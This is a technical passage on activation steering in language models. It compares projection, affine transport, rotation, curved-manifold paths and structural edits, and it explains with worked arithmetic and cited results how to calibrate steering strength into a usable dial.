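Projection is the setpoint rule with a target of zero. In the toy network, removing the formality reading at z2 turns (1.3, 1.6) into (0, 1.6), but the next layer uses the second number to bring the reading back to 0.32. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) describes the usual recipe, which picks one direction and removes it at every token and every layer because later layers can restore it.

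*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) found that a direction taken from layer 40 could produce a behaviour the paper calls derailing. Projecting this direction out at all 80 layers removed most of the behaviour, although 9 derailed answers remained in one half of the test and 5 in the other. Removing a random direction instead changed the text of 42 of 50 answers in the first half and 44 of 50 in the second, but the model kept derailing. This comparison matters because almost any intervention at 80 layers will change some words.

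A designer can also write the projection into the weights. If neither the embedding nor any layer adds anything along v to the residual stream, the reading is zero throughout. *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering* (2024) applies this to every matrix W that writes to the stream:

W′ = W − v(vᵀW)

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) uses the same idea against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch a model to a planted behaviour. The edited model needs no extra code when it runs, but the operator no longer has a setting to adjust.

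*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that projection gives no control over degree and does not guarantee an activation the network can use. The paper reports that projection made one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produce nonsense. The formality sentences show how this could happen. The informal ones have readings between 1.2 and 1.6, so a reading of zero is lower than that of any real informal sentence. A setpoint of 1.4, the informal average, would remove the formality and stay within the normal range. Projection to zero is the right choice when inputs without the concept have a reading of zero, or when a researcher wants to know whether a behaviour depends on a direction.

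### Affine transport

A setpoint gives every input the same reading, but real formal sentences differ from one another. Affine transport tries to reproduce that variation by mapping the whole group of activations without the behaviour onto the group with it. For a single reading r, with averages m₋ and m₊ and standard deviations s₋ and s₊ in the two groups, the rule is

r′ = m₊ + (s₊/s₋)(r − m₋)

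The formal readings in the example are 5.4, 6.4 and 7.4, which is five times the spread of the informal ones.

| Informal sentence | Reading | Adding 5 | Setpoint of 6.4 | Affine transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1.2 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.4 |
| (1, 1) | 1.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| (0, 2) | 1.6 | 6.6 | 6.4 | 7.4 |

All three methods match the formal average, but only transport also matches the spread. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) cites similar earlier results, in which linear steering matches the mean of a target distribution but can leave its higher moments unconstrained.

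For whole activations, the ratio of standard deviations becomes a matrix S:

z′ = m₊ + S(z − m₋)

S = Σ₋^(−1/2) (Σ₋^(1/2) Σ₊ Σ₋^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ₋^(−1/2)

The covariance matrices Σ₋ and Σ₊ describe how the entries vary together in each group. If both groups are normally distributed, this S turns one into the other with the least average squared movement. When the two covariance matrices are equal, S leaves its input unchanged, so the rule only adds the difference of means. A few hundred examples are far too few to estimate the covariances of several thousand entries, so in practice a designer has to treat each entry separately or work in a few dimensions.

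Transport also assumes that the input belongs to the group without the behaviour. If the operator leaves the control on for a sentence that is already formal, with a reading of 6.4, the rule raises the reading to 6.4 + 5 × 5 = 31.4. Addition would have raised it to 11.4, and the setpoint would have left it unchanged. Transport is worth the extra work when natural variation in the output matters and the designer can tell which group each input comes from.

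### Rotation, and the two effects of one coefficient

An activation z has a length, |z|, and an angle to the unit steering vector v. The cosine of that angle is c = (v·z)/|z|. Adding αv changes both the length and the angle, by amounts that depend on the activation. For example, if v = (1, 0), the activations (3, 4) and (6, 8) both have a cosine of 0.6. Adding 5v to the first gives (8, 4), which has a cosine of 0.89 and is 79% longer. Adding 5v to the second gives (11, 8), which has a cosine of 0.81 and is 36% longer.

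A transformer layer rescales the activation before attention and the MLP use it, so the activation's angle largely determines what the layer computes. The activation's length determines how far the layer's output can turn it when the two are added.

Rotation changes the angle and keeps the length. With w as the direction of the part of z perpendicular to v, and γ as the cosine that the operator wants, the rule is

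z′ = |z|(γv + √(1 − γ²) w)

For γ = 0.8, this turns (3, 4) into (4, 3). The designer can reach the same angle by addition, with an α computed for each token:

α = |z| (γ√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²) − c)

For (3, 4), α is 2.33 and the result is (5.33, 4), with a length of 6.67. In effect, this sets the cosine to a target value. Addition keeps the second number, which measures everything other than the concept, at 4, while rotation reduces it to 3.

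Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested whether an activation's angle or its length encodes the concept, and which of the two affects the quality of the text. They used seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. First they trained probes on full activations, on activations scaled to length one, and on the length alone. For sentiment in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the accuracies were 92.5%, 92.4% and 53.4%, respectively, where guessing gives about 50%. The pattern was similar for the other models and datasets, so these concepts are encoded almost entirely in the angle.

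They then steered at a layer three quarters of the way through each model. They rotated the activation vector to a fixed angle and either kept its length or multiplied it by 1.2. They measured damage by dividing the steered model's perplexity by the unsteered model's. Perplexity is higher the worse a model predicts ordinary text.

| Target cosine γ | Gain on the task, length kept (points) | Perplexity ratio, length kept | Perplexity ratio, length × 1.2 |
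|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 6.03 | 1.71 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 6.72 | 7.98 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 3.45 | 151.8 | 83.5 |

At γ = 0.3, which gives most of the benefit with much less damage than γ = 0.7, the length of the activation makes almost no difference. Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that the angle controls the concept and the length controls stability, because the longer activation cut perplexity by a factor of 1.8 at γ = 0.7. But no operator would use that setting, since perplexity there is 83 times its normal value and the model has largely lost the ability to predict ordinary text. The gain on the task is also smaller than at γ = 0.3.

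They also compared rotation with the matched addition. At large angles, addition did much less harm to perplexity and general knowledge. They hypothesize that when the concept takes up more of an activation of fixed length, less room is left for everything else. This is consistent with the geometry. For an activation that starts perpendicular to v, rotating to γ = 0.7 shrinks the rest of its content to 71% of its former size, while matched addition keeps all of it and increases the length by 40%. In another test, they kept the length and the cosine fixed and turned only the perpendicular part, by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). Perplexity rose by 22 to 23%, so the network uses that part.

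They also took an ordinary addition with the same α at every token and rescaled the result to the length from before the addition. The rescaling changes only the length, yet perplexity stayed close to that of plain addition at all strengths. This is hard to reconcile with the comparison with rotation, which suggests that length matters enough for the rescaling to have visibly raised perplexity.

An angular target is most useful in models whose activations vary a lot in length, because a single α rotates some activations much further than others. At the last token of the prompt, the standard deviation of activation length was 53% of the mean in Gemma-2-9B and 8% in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama and Qwen models, the activation at the first token of a prompt can also be far longer than the rest, so a fixed α hardly rotates it. Where lengths are similar, plain addition gives nearly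 the same control and is simpler.

### Following a curved path

Some concepts, such as days of the week, have no "more" or "less". A control that moves a model's answer from Monday to Thursday should pass through Tuesday and Wednesday, and if it continues, it should return to Monday. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* uses this example to explain the problem. A manifold here is a smooth curve or surface along which the activations lie.

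Wurgaft and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", using every starting day and steps of one to seven days, for a total of 49 prompts. They recorded the last token's activation at layer 28 and used principal component analysis to reduce it to 64 numbers. Then they averaged the activations that had the same correct answer, which gave one point for each day of the week. In the first two principal components, the points form a rough circle in calendar order.

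Each day's angle on this circle serves as its coordinate u. The researchers drew a periodic cubic spline through the seven points, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces that joins up with itself. The spline is a function s that converts any angle, including one between two days, into an activation. To steer from one day to another, they moved the coordinate and read the activation off the curve. The comparison was a straight line between the same two points:

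curved path: z′(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁)

straight path: z′(t) = (1 − t)z₀ + t z₁

They took 50 steps from t = 0 to t = 1. At each step they replaced the model's activation with the new one and recorded the probability of each day and the total probability of all other words, averaged over 16 prompts.

The probability moved steadily from each day to the next along the curve, but along the straight line it jumped between non-adjacent days, which the paper calls teleportation. In some cases, unrelated words became more likely near the middle than any single value of the concept.

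If the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is 0.22 from the centre. It is 0.81 from the nearest days, Tuesday and Wednesday, and 1.22 from the furthest, Saturday, so the activation there hardly distinguishes between the days. The midpoint of the curve is 0.45 from the nearest days and 2 from the furthest. The straight path does worse still if the days also differ in dimensions outside the circle. A blend of Monday and Thursday contains half of what is specific to each and nothing specific to Tuesday, so little in it would lead the model to answer "Tuesday" along the way.

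To measure this, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve to the model's unsteered outputs. They averaged the output probabilities for each correct answer, took square roots, and drew a spline through the results. They defined the distance between a steered output p and an output q on this curve as −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), which is zero when the two are identical. For each path, they summed the distance from the steered output to the nearest q at every step. They did the same for months, letters and people's ages; letters and ages lie on an open curve instead of a loop.

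| Task | Total distance from natural outputs: curved path | Straight path | Correlation with distance between outputs: along the curve | In a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The last two columns compare distances between pairs of activations with distances between the matching outputs, measured along the output curve. With ages, the distance along the curve predicts almost perfectly how different the answers are, while the straight-line distance between two activations predicts it poorly.

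The researchers also ran the test in reverse, choosing a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it. The paths they found lay closer to the activation curve than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages. This is good evidence that the curve is a property of the network, because the search targeted only the outputs. However, the search had an advantage because it was run in the same reduced space in which they had fitted the curve.

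The steered paths are harder to compare. The curved method replaced only the 64 components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation, while the straight method replaced the whole activation with a blend of two averages. Some of the extra distance may therefore come from erasing other information about the prompt. Running the straight path inside the same 64 components would show how much. Ordinary steering also adds αv to the existing activation instead of replacing it, so the figures don't show how far ordinary steering would stray.

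The method extends to surfaces. Wurgaft and colleagues gave the model long random walks over a 5 × 5 grid of unrelated words, so that it could learn which words were neighbours. They then fitted a two-dimensional sheet to the activations. Moving along one coordinate of the sheet changed the model's vertical position in the grid but barely affected its horizontal position.

A curve is the right choice for a concept with several ordered values, if the designer has examples of each. For the letters, ages and grid, the researchers already knew the order and used it as the coordinate. They measured only the next token, on tasks where the answer is the concept itself. They leave open whether refusal or sycophancy has a similar shape. A behaviour with only two labelled groups has too few points to determine a curve.

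### Replacing one part of a structure

Sometimes the operator wants to change which word fills a position, or which position a word fills. A sum of concept directions cannot express this, because "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same concepts. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, describe activations as sums of pairs instead. Each pair joins a filler, such as "cats", to a role, such as subject:

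z ≈ W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

The product f ⊗ r multiplies every entry of the filler's vector by every entry of the role's vector. The researchers' method, DISCOVER, learns the vectors, the matrix W and the offset b that bring the right-hand side as close as possible to the network's activations. They tested it on GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and English grammar. When they replaced the model's activations for the whole input with the approximation, average accuracy fell by at most 2.36 percentage points on any task.

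To edit the input's structure, they subtract the old pair and add the new one:

z′ = z − W(f_old ⊗ r_old) + W(f_new ⊗ r_new)

In the problem −2 + 3 × −4, changing the filler 3 to 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. Changing a role can move a word within a sentence. When an edit moved "polite" from the object to the subject in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the model continued as if it had been given "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Such edits worked 98.0% of the time for adjectives and 89.2% for prepositional phrases. The average success rate across 31 types of edit was 90.3%. Without edits, GPT-OSS solves only 76% of the logic problems, so some of the failures may be the model's own mistakes rather than failed edits.

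McCoy and colleagues found that each token also carries information about the tokens before it, so they changed every affected activation at every layer. When they edited only the token in question, changing the filler worked almost as well, but changing the role became much less reliable. A word's position, unlike its identity, seems to be spread over the sentence.

This kind of edit has no adjustable strength, and the designer must know which pair the activation currently contains. It suits tasks with an explicit structure, such as a formula or a sentence with a known grammar. For each of the six tasks, the researchers had to write a procedure that assigns every token its role. Analyzing this one model took a little over 3,000 GPU hours.

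## Calibrating the strength of the control

The size of the push depends on both α and the steering vector's length, so an operator who knows only α can predict very little about what the model will do. Designers also disagree about whether to scale the vector first. To examine the strong end of the range, Taimeskhanov and colleagues used α = 200 with vectors at their original length and α = 2,000 with vectors scaled to length one. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses fixed strengths of 1 and 1.5. These figures can't be compared directly because they have no common unit.

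Dividing the length of the push by the typical length of an activation at the same layer solves part of the problem, but the ratio does not predict how strongly the push will affect a given concept or how much it will harm a given task. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Procedural Memory*, applied a fixed difference-of-means push to Qwen3-8B while it worked through simulated tasks. Its success rate on household chores rose from 39.6% to 47.0%, while its average reward on a simulated shopping site fell from 46.3 to 20.7. The comparison does not show whether the strength or the direction of the push was wrong for shopping, but a designer who had tuned the control only on the chores would not have expected the drop.

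An operator needs the response curve, the measured relation between the control's strength and the model's behaviour. There is now some theory about the curve's expected shape.

### Why most words rise and then fall

Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out the effect of α in a model simple enough to solve exactly. Its vocabulary splits into separate groups of tokens, one per concept. Each context, meaning the text so far, uses tokens from only one group, though the next token may come from any group. A token is more likely after a context from its own group than after a context from another group. The model has no layers. It stores one activation for each context and multiplies it by a matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The researchers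 also assume perfect training, so the model's probabilities match the data exactly.

The steering vector is a difference of means over equal numbers of contexts with and without the target concept. Because the logits are linear in the activation, adding αv raises each token's logit by α times a fixed number, which the paper calls the token's log-odds (up to a constant shared by all tokens, which softmax ignores):

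M(z) = average of log p(z | context with the concept) − average of log p(z | context without it)

A token with probability 0.2 after every context with the concept and 0.02 after every other has M = log 10, or about 2.3. Steering then reweights the original probabilities:

p_α(z) = p(z) exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) exp(αM(z′))

For this token, α = 1 multiplies the numerator by 10 and α = 2 multiplies it by 100. In the simplified model, M is positive for every token of the target concept and zero or negative for every other token.

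The numerator of a target token only ever grows with α, so the fall has to come from the denominator. Differentiating gives

dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z) (M(z) − M̄(α))

where M̄(α) is the average log-odds over all tokens, weighted by their steered probabilities. A token gains probability as long as its own log-odds exceed this average. But the average itself keeps climbing, because its rate of change is the variance of M, which is positive. Sooner or later it overtakes every token except those with the highest log-odds of all, and from then on the overtaken token loses probability. Tokens outside the concept have lower log-odds, so the average passes them earlier, for some of them before α has even reached zero.

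An example with three tokens is enough to show this. Suppose their logits are −3 + 2α, −1 + α and 2 − α, and the first two tokens belong to the target concept. The log-odds of the three tokens are then 2, 1 and −1.

| α | First token | Second token | Third token | First two together | Average log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.006 | 0.047 | 0.946 | 0.05 | −0.89 |
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.33 | −0.24 |
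| 1.90 | 0.384 | 0.425 | 0.191 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.721 | 0.265 | 0.013 | 0.99 | 1.69 |
| 4 | 0.880 | 0.119 | 0.001 | >0.99 | 1.88 |

The second token's probability rises from 0.047 to 0.425, then falls to 0.119. It peaks at α = 1.90, where the average log-odds equal the second token's value of 1. If another prompt starts the first token at a logit of −1 instead of −3, the second token peaks at α = 1.23, even though the control is the same.

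### Why the whole concept follows an S-curve

The first two tokens together never fall. If P is the total probability of the target concept, then

dP/dα = P(1 − P) × (average M inside the concept − average M outside it)

The difference in brackets is always positive. The factor P(1 − P) is largest when P is 1/2 and close to zero when P is near 0 or 1, so the total rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the curve is a hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function, once the α axis is suitably stretched.

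In the example, the concept's total probability has reached most of its maximum by α = 1.90. Raising α to 4 adds 0.19 to that total but more than doubles the first token's probability, from 0.38 to 0.88. Past the steep part of the curve, extra strength mainly narrows the choice of words within the concept, so a long text would repeat the same word.

The researchers measure the cost of steering by cross-entropy, the average of −log of the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. For small α, they prove that it rises by approximately

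½ α² × (variance of M, averaged over contexts)

The formula has no linear term in the strength α because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum of the loss. Doubling a small α therefore quadruples the increase in loss. For the three-token prompt, the variance is 0.233. At α = 0.1, the formula and the exact calculation both give an increase of about 0.0012. At α = 1, the formula gives 0.12 but the exact increase is 0.24, so the quadratic approximation holds only for small α.

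Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily degrades global performance. Their theorem concerns the prediction of ordinary text, averaged over everything the model was trained on, so a steered model can still do better on a task that it handled badly before.

At very high strengths, a real transformer behaves differently from the simplified model. It rescales the activation before computing the logits, so a large enough αv outweighs the prompt's contribution. The logits then provably approach those of the steering vector alone. Cross-entropy levels off, and the model gives the same next-token probabilities for every prompt.

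### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered eleven models towards twelve concepts, including joy, lying and medicine. The models ranged from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to a Qwen 3 model with 8 billion. In the main experiments, each vector was the average activation over 500 texts about the concept minus the average over 500 other texts. Google's Gemma 3 12B wrote the texts about the concept, and the model to be steered wrote the others from an empty prompt.

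The rise and fall of individual tokens appeared across models and concepts. The tokens that dominated at α = 200 usually fitted the concept, such as "cardiovascular" and "neurological" for medicine. Steering at early layers produced curves of the same shape, but the tokens had less to do with the concept. Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around zero and flat at the extremes, as the theory predicts.

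The S-curve prediction held less well. At each strength, the model generated 32 completions for each of 12 prompts, and Gemma 3 12B judged whether the concept was present. According to the paper, the prediction was "more often true than false", with cleaner curves for joy than for lying. Sometimes punctuation marks became the most likely tokens and the text became incoherent before the concept became common in the completions. When Gemma 3 1B was steered towards evil, the curve rose, dipped and rose again. The first rise came from words like "cold" and "sad", which the judge had wrongly counted as evil, and a stricter judging prompt removed most of it.

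That judge had instructions to accept any word linked to the concept, even in nonsensical text, so a model that only repeated "murderous" would have received the full score for evil. The curves therefore mostly measure whether words related to the concept appeared.

A designer can probably take the shapes of the curves from the theory, but not the numbers, because real contexts mix several concepts, few concepts correspond to a fixed list of words, and many layers of a real network lie between the push and the output. When the researchers steered at intermediate layers, the tokens that came to dominate were generally not those with the most extreme log-odds. The two matched only at the final layer. For a control that acts halfway through the model, a designer therefore can't compute M from a set of examples and read off the best α, and has to measure the curve instead.

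### From a response curve to a dial

The theory does narrow the search. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the largest strength at which the output has not yet degenerated, then looking below it for the strongest effect that keeps the loss of quality within a set limit. Their result about large α also provides a simple test for degeneration that needs no judge. If the model's next-token probabilities are nearly the same for several unrelated prompts, α is far too high.

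The designer runs a set of test prompts at several strengths within the remaining range and, for each strength, records how often the output shows the trait and how often it is coherent. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| α | Outputs with the trait | Coherent outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 98% |
| 1 | 12% | 97% |
| 2 | 45% | 95% |
| 3 | 80% | 88% |
| 4 | 84% | 60% |

The next step is to set a minimum coherence, which is a product decision that the data can't settle. With a minimum of 85%, the highest tested strength that passes is α = 3. Stopping there gives up little, because the final increase in strength would have added only 4 points of the trait while reducing coherence by 28 points.

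The dial should run evenly from the lowest usable level of the trait to the highest, here from 5% to 80%. Its midpoint is 42.5%. To find the α that produces this level, the designer reads the curve backwards. The level lies between 12% at α = 1 and 45% at α = 2, and linear interpolation gives

α = 1 + (42.5 − 12)/(45 − 12) = 1.92

Repeating the calculation at other positions gives the whole control map from dial to coefficient.

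| Dial | Target level of the trait | α |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0 |
| 25 | 23.75% | 1.36 |
| 50 | 42.5% | 1.92 |
| 75 | 61.25% | 2.46 |
| 100 | 80% | 3 |

If the designer had divided the range of α evenly, the dial's midpoint would have been α = 1.5, where the trait appears in about 28.5% of outputs. The first third of the dial would hardly have changed how often the trait appears.

The inversion can be no more accurate than the measurements. If each percentage comes from 100 outputs, a measured 45% has a standard error of about 5 points. The curve rises by roughly 34 points per unit of α near 45%, so the error in α is about 0.15. With 400 outputs, the error would be half as large.

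Using a curve to find the strength that gives a chosen level also requires that the curve never falls. In the three-token example, the second token has a probability of about a quarter at α = 1 and again near α = 3. A designer who measured "formality" by counting one word would find two strengths for the same level, with no way to choose between them. It is safer to measure the whole concept and, if the measured curve does fall, to keep the strength below the point where it first does so.

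Heyman and Vandeputte use a related procedure to compare steering methods whose coefficients α have different units. They set a target coherence of 80 out of 100, search for the strengths that give coherence just above and just below it, and interpolate the trait score between them. This lets them compare methods at the same coherence.

A response curve has to be measured again whenever the vector, layer, model or set of test prompts changes. It is also an average, so a dial at 50 may produce the trait in 42.5% of outputs overall, but in 10% of replies to one type of question and 75% of replies to another. No single coefficient α can correct this variation, so several groups have replaced the fixed α with a rule that computes it during the run.

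### Limiting the change in the output

One such rule puts a ceiling on how far steering may move the model's predictions. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the original next-token probabilities p with the steered ones p_α:

KL = Σ p(z) log(p(z)/p_α(z))

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same. In the simplified model above, its average over contexts equals the rise in cross-entropy. At each token, the control uses the operator's α if the divergence stays under the limit, and otherwise lowers α until it does.

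A limit of 0.5 allows α up to about 1.3 for the three-token prompt, but only 0.97 for the second prompt, where the first token starts at −1. The concept's total probability is then about 0.50 for the first prompt and 0.56 for the second, so in this example the limit makes the results more alike than one fixed α would.

A KL limit restricts the intended change as well as the damage. If a prompt makes the concept very unlikely, any strength that brings it out must change the probabilities a lot, so the limit blocks that strength. The control also needs the unsteered prediction for every token, which requires running the model a second time.

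Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, describe an earlier method, Dyn, which sets the steering coefficient for each token to the divergence between the steered and the original model, clamped to a fixed range. Dyn therefore steers strongly where steering would change the prediction and barely steers elsewhere, but it needs two passes per token. Hsu and colleagues leave Dyn out of their main comparison, so their results do not show whether its benefits justify the extra computation.

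### Staying within the target distribution

Vogels and colleagues limit the activation instead of the output. They collect activations at the last token of prompts where the model shows the wanted behaviour, and treat them as a cloud of points. The control then pushes each activation as far along the steering vector as possible without leaving the cloud.

To decide where the cloud ends, they first use principal component analysis to reduce the activations to the few directions that hold 40% of the variation. They then use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from the centre of a group in units of the group's own spread in each direction. The limit ε is the distance within which 95% of the collected examples lie. The condition on α is a quadratic inequality:

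aα² + bα + c ≤ 0

The numbers a, b and c depend on the current activation, the steering vector, and the centre and spread of the cloud. The control uses the larger root, which is where the line of the push leaves the cloud. If there is no real root, the line misses the cloud, and the control uses the closest point, α = −b/2a.

In one dimension this becomes the setpoint rule, with the target at the far edge of the group. Suppose formal sentences have an average reading of 6.4 and a standard deviation of 1, and the limit is two standard deviations. The control then moves every reading to 8.4, pushing an informal sentence at 1.4 by 7 and a formal one at 7.4 by 1. With more dimensions, the edge lies in a different place for each activation.

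Vogels and colleagues compared their method with fixed strengths and with MERA, an earlier method that pushes only when the reading is below a threshold. They scored each method by the share of unwanted answers it corrected, with negative scores when it spoiled good ones. The table averages their free-text results over three behaviours and six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

| Method | Share of unwanted answers corrected | Perplexity |
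|---|---|---|
| In-distribution steering | 0.54 | 4.75 |
| Fixed strength of 1 | 0.32 | 4.29 |
| Fixed strength of 1.5 | 0.27 | 4.57 |
| MERA | 0.18 | 7.66 |

On average, in-distribution steering corrected the most answers, with a small rise in perplexity. On refusal, the fixed strength of 1 did better than in-distribution steering on three of the six models and worse on the other three, and its perplexity was lower on all six. The advantage of in-distribution steering came from the other two behaviours, hallucination and a preference for immediate rewards, where the fixed strengths barely worked.

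The fixed strengths may have been too low. On Gemma-2-2B, the average coefficient over all layers and tokens was 0.08 for the fixed strength of 1, and between 0.12 and 0.33 for in-distribution steering. A fixed strength tuned separately for each behaviour would have been a stronger baseline, and it is what a careful designer would use. MERA was also at a disadvantage, because its threshold had been calibrated on a dataset of spam text messages. On refusal, it made Gemma-2-2B repeat the word "here".

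There is fairly good evidence that a limit of this kind prevents collapse, since one set of parameters worked for every model and behaviour, but weaker evidence that it beats a well-calibrated constant. The cloud also comes from the last token of each prompt, but the control applies it to every token of the reply, and activations in the middle of a sentence may normally lie somewhere else.

### Computing the coefficient from the activation

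Both of these rules limit the damage. Neither determines how much steering the task requires. Hsu and colleagues train a rule for this, which they call CLAS, for contextual linear activation steering. At each layer it has a second vector, the sensing vector c, and a constant c₀:

z′ = z + (c·z + c₀)v

The steering vector v comes from labelled prompts, as usual, and stays fixed. Training adjusts only c and c₀ to make the steered model assign high probability to ten example completions that show the wanted behaviour. Two familiar rules are special cases. If c is zero, the push is always c₀v. If c is −v and c₀ is the target β*, the push is (β* − v·z)v, which is the setpoint rule. Training can find either of these rules, or one that depends on quite different information in the activation.

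The researchers tested eleven tasks on four models, with 50 test prompts per task. The prompts never mentioned the behaviour, so the steering had to supply it. The table gives the average accuracy with steering vectors from Recursive Feature Machines and the time needed to tune the strength.

| Model | Fixed coefficient | CLAS | Tuning time, fixed (seconds) | Tuning time, CLAS (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
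| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.1 | 86.5 | 3,623 | 168 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.4 | 88.0 | 10,604 | 218 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8 | 83.6 | 3,910 | 195 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 51.3 | 58.9 | 2,130 | 68 |

CLAS is faster than tuning a fixed coefficient because it only needs the probabilities of existing completions, whereas tuning requires generating and judging full replies at every strength.

Averaged over the models, accuracy on step-by-step arithmetic rose from 42% to 76%, and on avoiding repetition from 58.5% to 93.8%. The two methods were about level on shifting to positive sentiment (87.5% against 86%), and the fixed coefficient was ahead on pompous vocabulary (81.8% against 77%). This pattern makes sense because a worked solution needs different steering at different points, while a pompous text is pompous throughout. CLAS can also steer in opposite directions within one reply. In one example, the model filled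 in a form with two sentiment fields, and the control made one positive and the other negative without changing the copied text between them.

Varying the coefficient is not enough by itself. DSAS, which multiplies a fixed strength by the output of a probe that detects when steering is needed, did about as well as the fixed coefficient. Hsu and colleagues attribute this to two problems. The probes are trained to detect when to steer but not how strongly, and a single scalar cannot suit layers whose activations differ in norm. The fixed coefficient also has the second problem, so some of the gain from CLAS probably comes from setting the strength separately for each layer.

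With a fixed coefficient, replacing the steering vector with a random direction rarely worked. But with CLAS, a random direction reached 72.4% on Qwen2.5-7B, higher than the proper steering vector did with a fixed coefficient. On Llama-3.1-70B it reached 65.6%. Even changing a single neuron at each layer gave 64.0% on the Qwen model. The proper vector was still clearly better on average, but random directions were competitive on six of the eleven tasks.

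If a meaningless direction can produce the behaviour, then much of the control lies in the sensing vectors, which nobody has labelled. Hsu and colleagues argue that CLAS stays interpretable because its steering directions detect their concepts well, with an average accuracy of 93 to 97%. This holds for the directions, but it doesn't explain why the coefficient is large on one token and negative on the next. The formula also gives the operator no way to adjust the strength, because training fixes it. A designer could multiply the whole steering term by a number, but would then have to calibrate that number like any other α.

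### Learning the coefficient from a prompt

Heyman and Vandeputte keep the dial. Their method, prompt steering replacement (PSR), uses

z′ = z + α λ(z) v, where λ(z) = max(0, w·z + b)

The function λ sets the relative strength of the push on each token, and α scales the whole intervention. The researchers fit w, b and v so that the push on each token resembles the change that an instruction, such as "be sycophantic", makes in that token's activation. They train only on replies in which the instruction worked, and they set α during training to the judge's score for how strongly the reply shows the trait. α = 1 therefore stands for a fully present trait, so the coefficient has a meaning even before anyone measures a response curve.

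The experiments covered three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) on three models. Trait scores, out of 100, were compared at the level of coherence that prompting reached. All the steering methods had been trained to copy the prompt's effect on the activations.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, same coefficient for every token | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
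| One layer, PSR | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| All layers, same coefficient for every token | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| All layers, PSR | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

At a single layer, letting the coefficient vary by token helps on every model. Steering at all layers helps far more, and varying the coefficient by token then adds little. On the AxBench concepts, with steering only at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the version with a constant coefficient did as well as PSR (0.903 against 0.900). Heyman and Vandeputte's finding that prompts act very unevenly across tokens is solid, but a control can sometimes work without copying that unevenness.

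The choice between a constant push and PSR matters much more for instructions about format. Here Heyman and Vandeputte left α at 1 for their own methods, without tuning it, and trained the methods to make the correct replies likely. With a constant push at one layer, Gemma-2-9B followed 13.4% of the instructions, barely more than the 11.4% it followed without steering. It followed 66.1% with PSR at the same layer and 85.7% with a plain prompt. For several types of instruction, training hardly reduced the gap between the push and the prompt's effect on the activations. Heyman and Vandeputte take this as a sign that a single direction is too simple for those instructions. If so, no choice of strength would be enough.

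## Allowing for what later layers do to the change

A control map sets an activation at one layer, but the output also depends on every later layer. Those layers may shrink the change, spread it into other directions or cancel part of it. In the network of two numbers, a push of 1 along the formality axis raised the final reading by 0.9, and the same push along the unlabelled axis raised it by 0.2.

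Control engineers have a large body of theory for dynamical systems, which are systems whose next state depends on their present state and an outside input. For example, a heated room's temperature a minute from now depends on its temperature now, the heat that leaks out and the heat from the radiator. In a steered network, the activation is the state, the push u is the input, and each layer is one time step. Treating the network this way lets a designer plan the pushes at all layers together, instead of choosing each one as if no layers came after it.

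### Why a proportional push leaves an error

The simplest controller pushes in proportion to the error, which is the gap between the target and the current reading. Suppose each layer keeps nine tenths of a reading x, and the target is 3. The control measures the reading as it enters a layer and adds K times the error to the layer's result, where K is the gain:

x′ = 0.9x + K(3 − x)

| Gain K | Readings after the first four layers, starting from 0 | Settles at |
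|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5, 2.1, 2.34, 2.44 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 3, 2.7, 2.73, 2.73 | 2.73 |
| 1.9 | 5.7, 0, 5.7, 0 | never |

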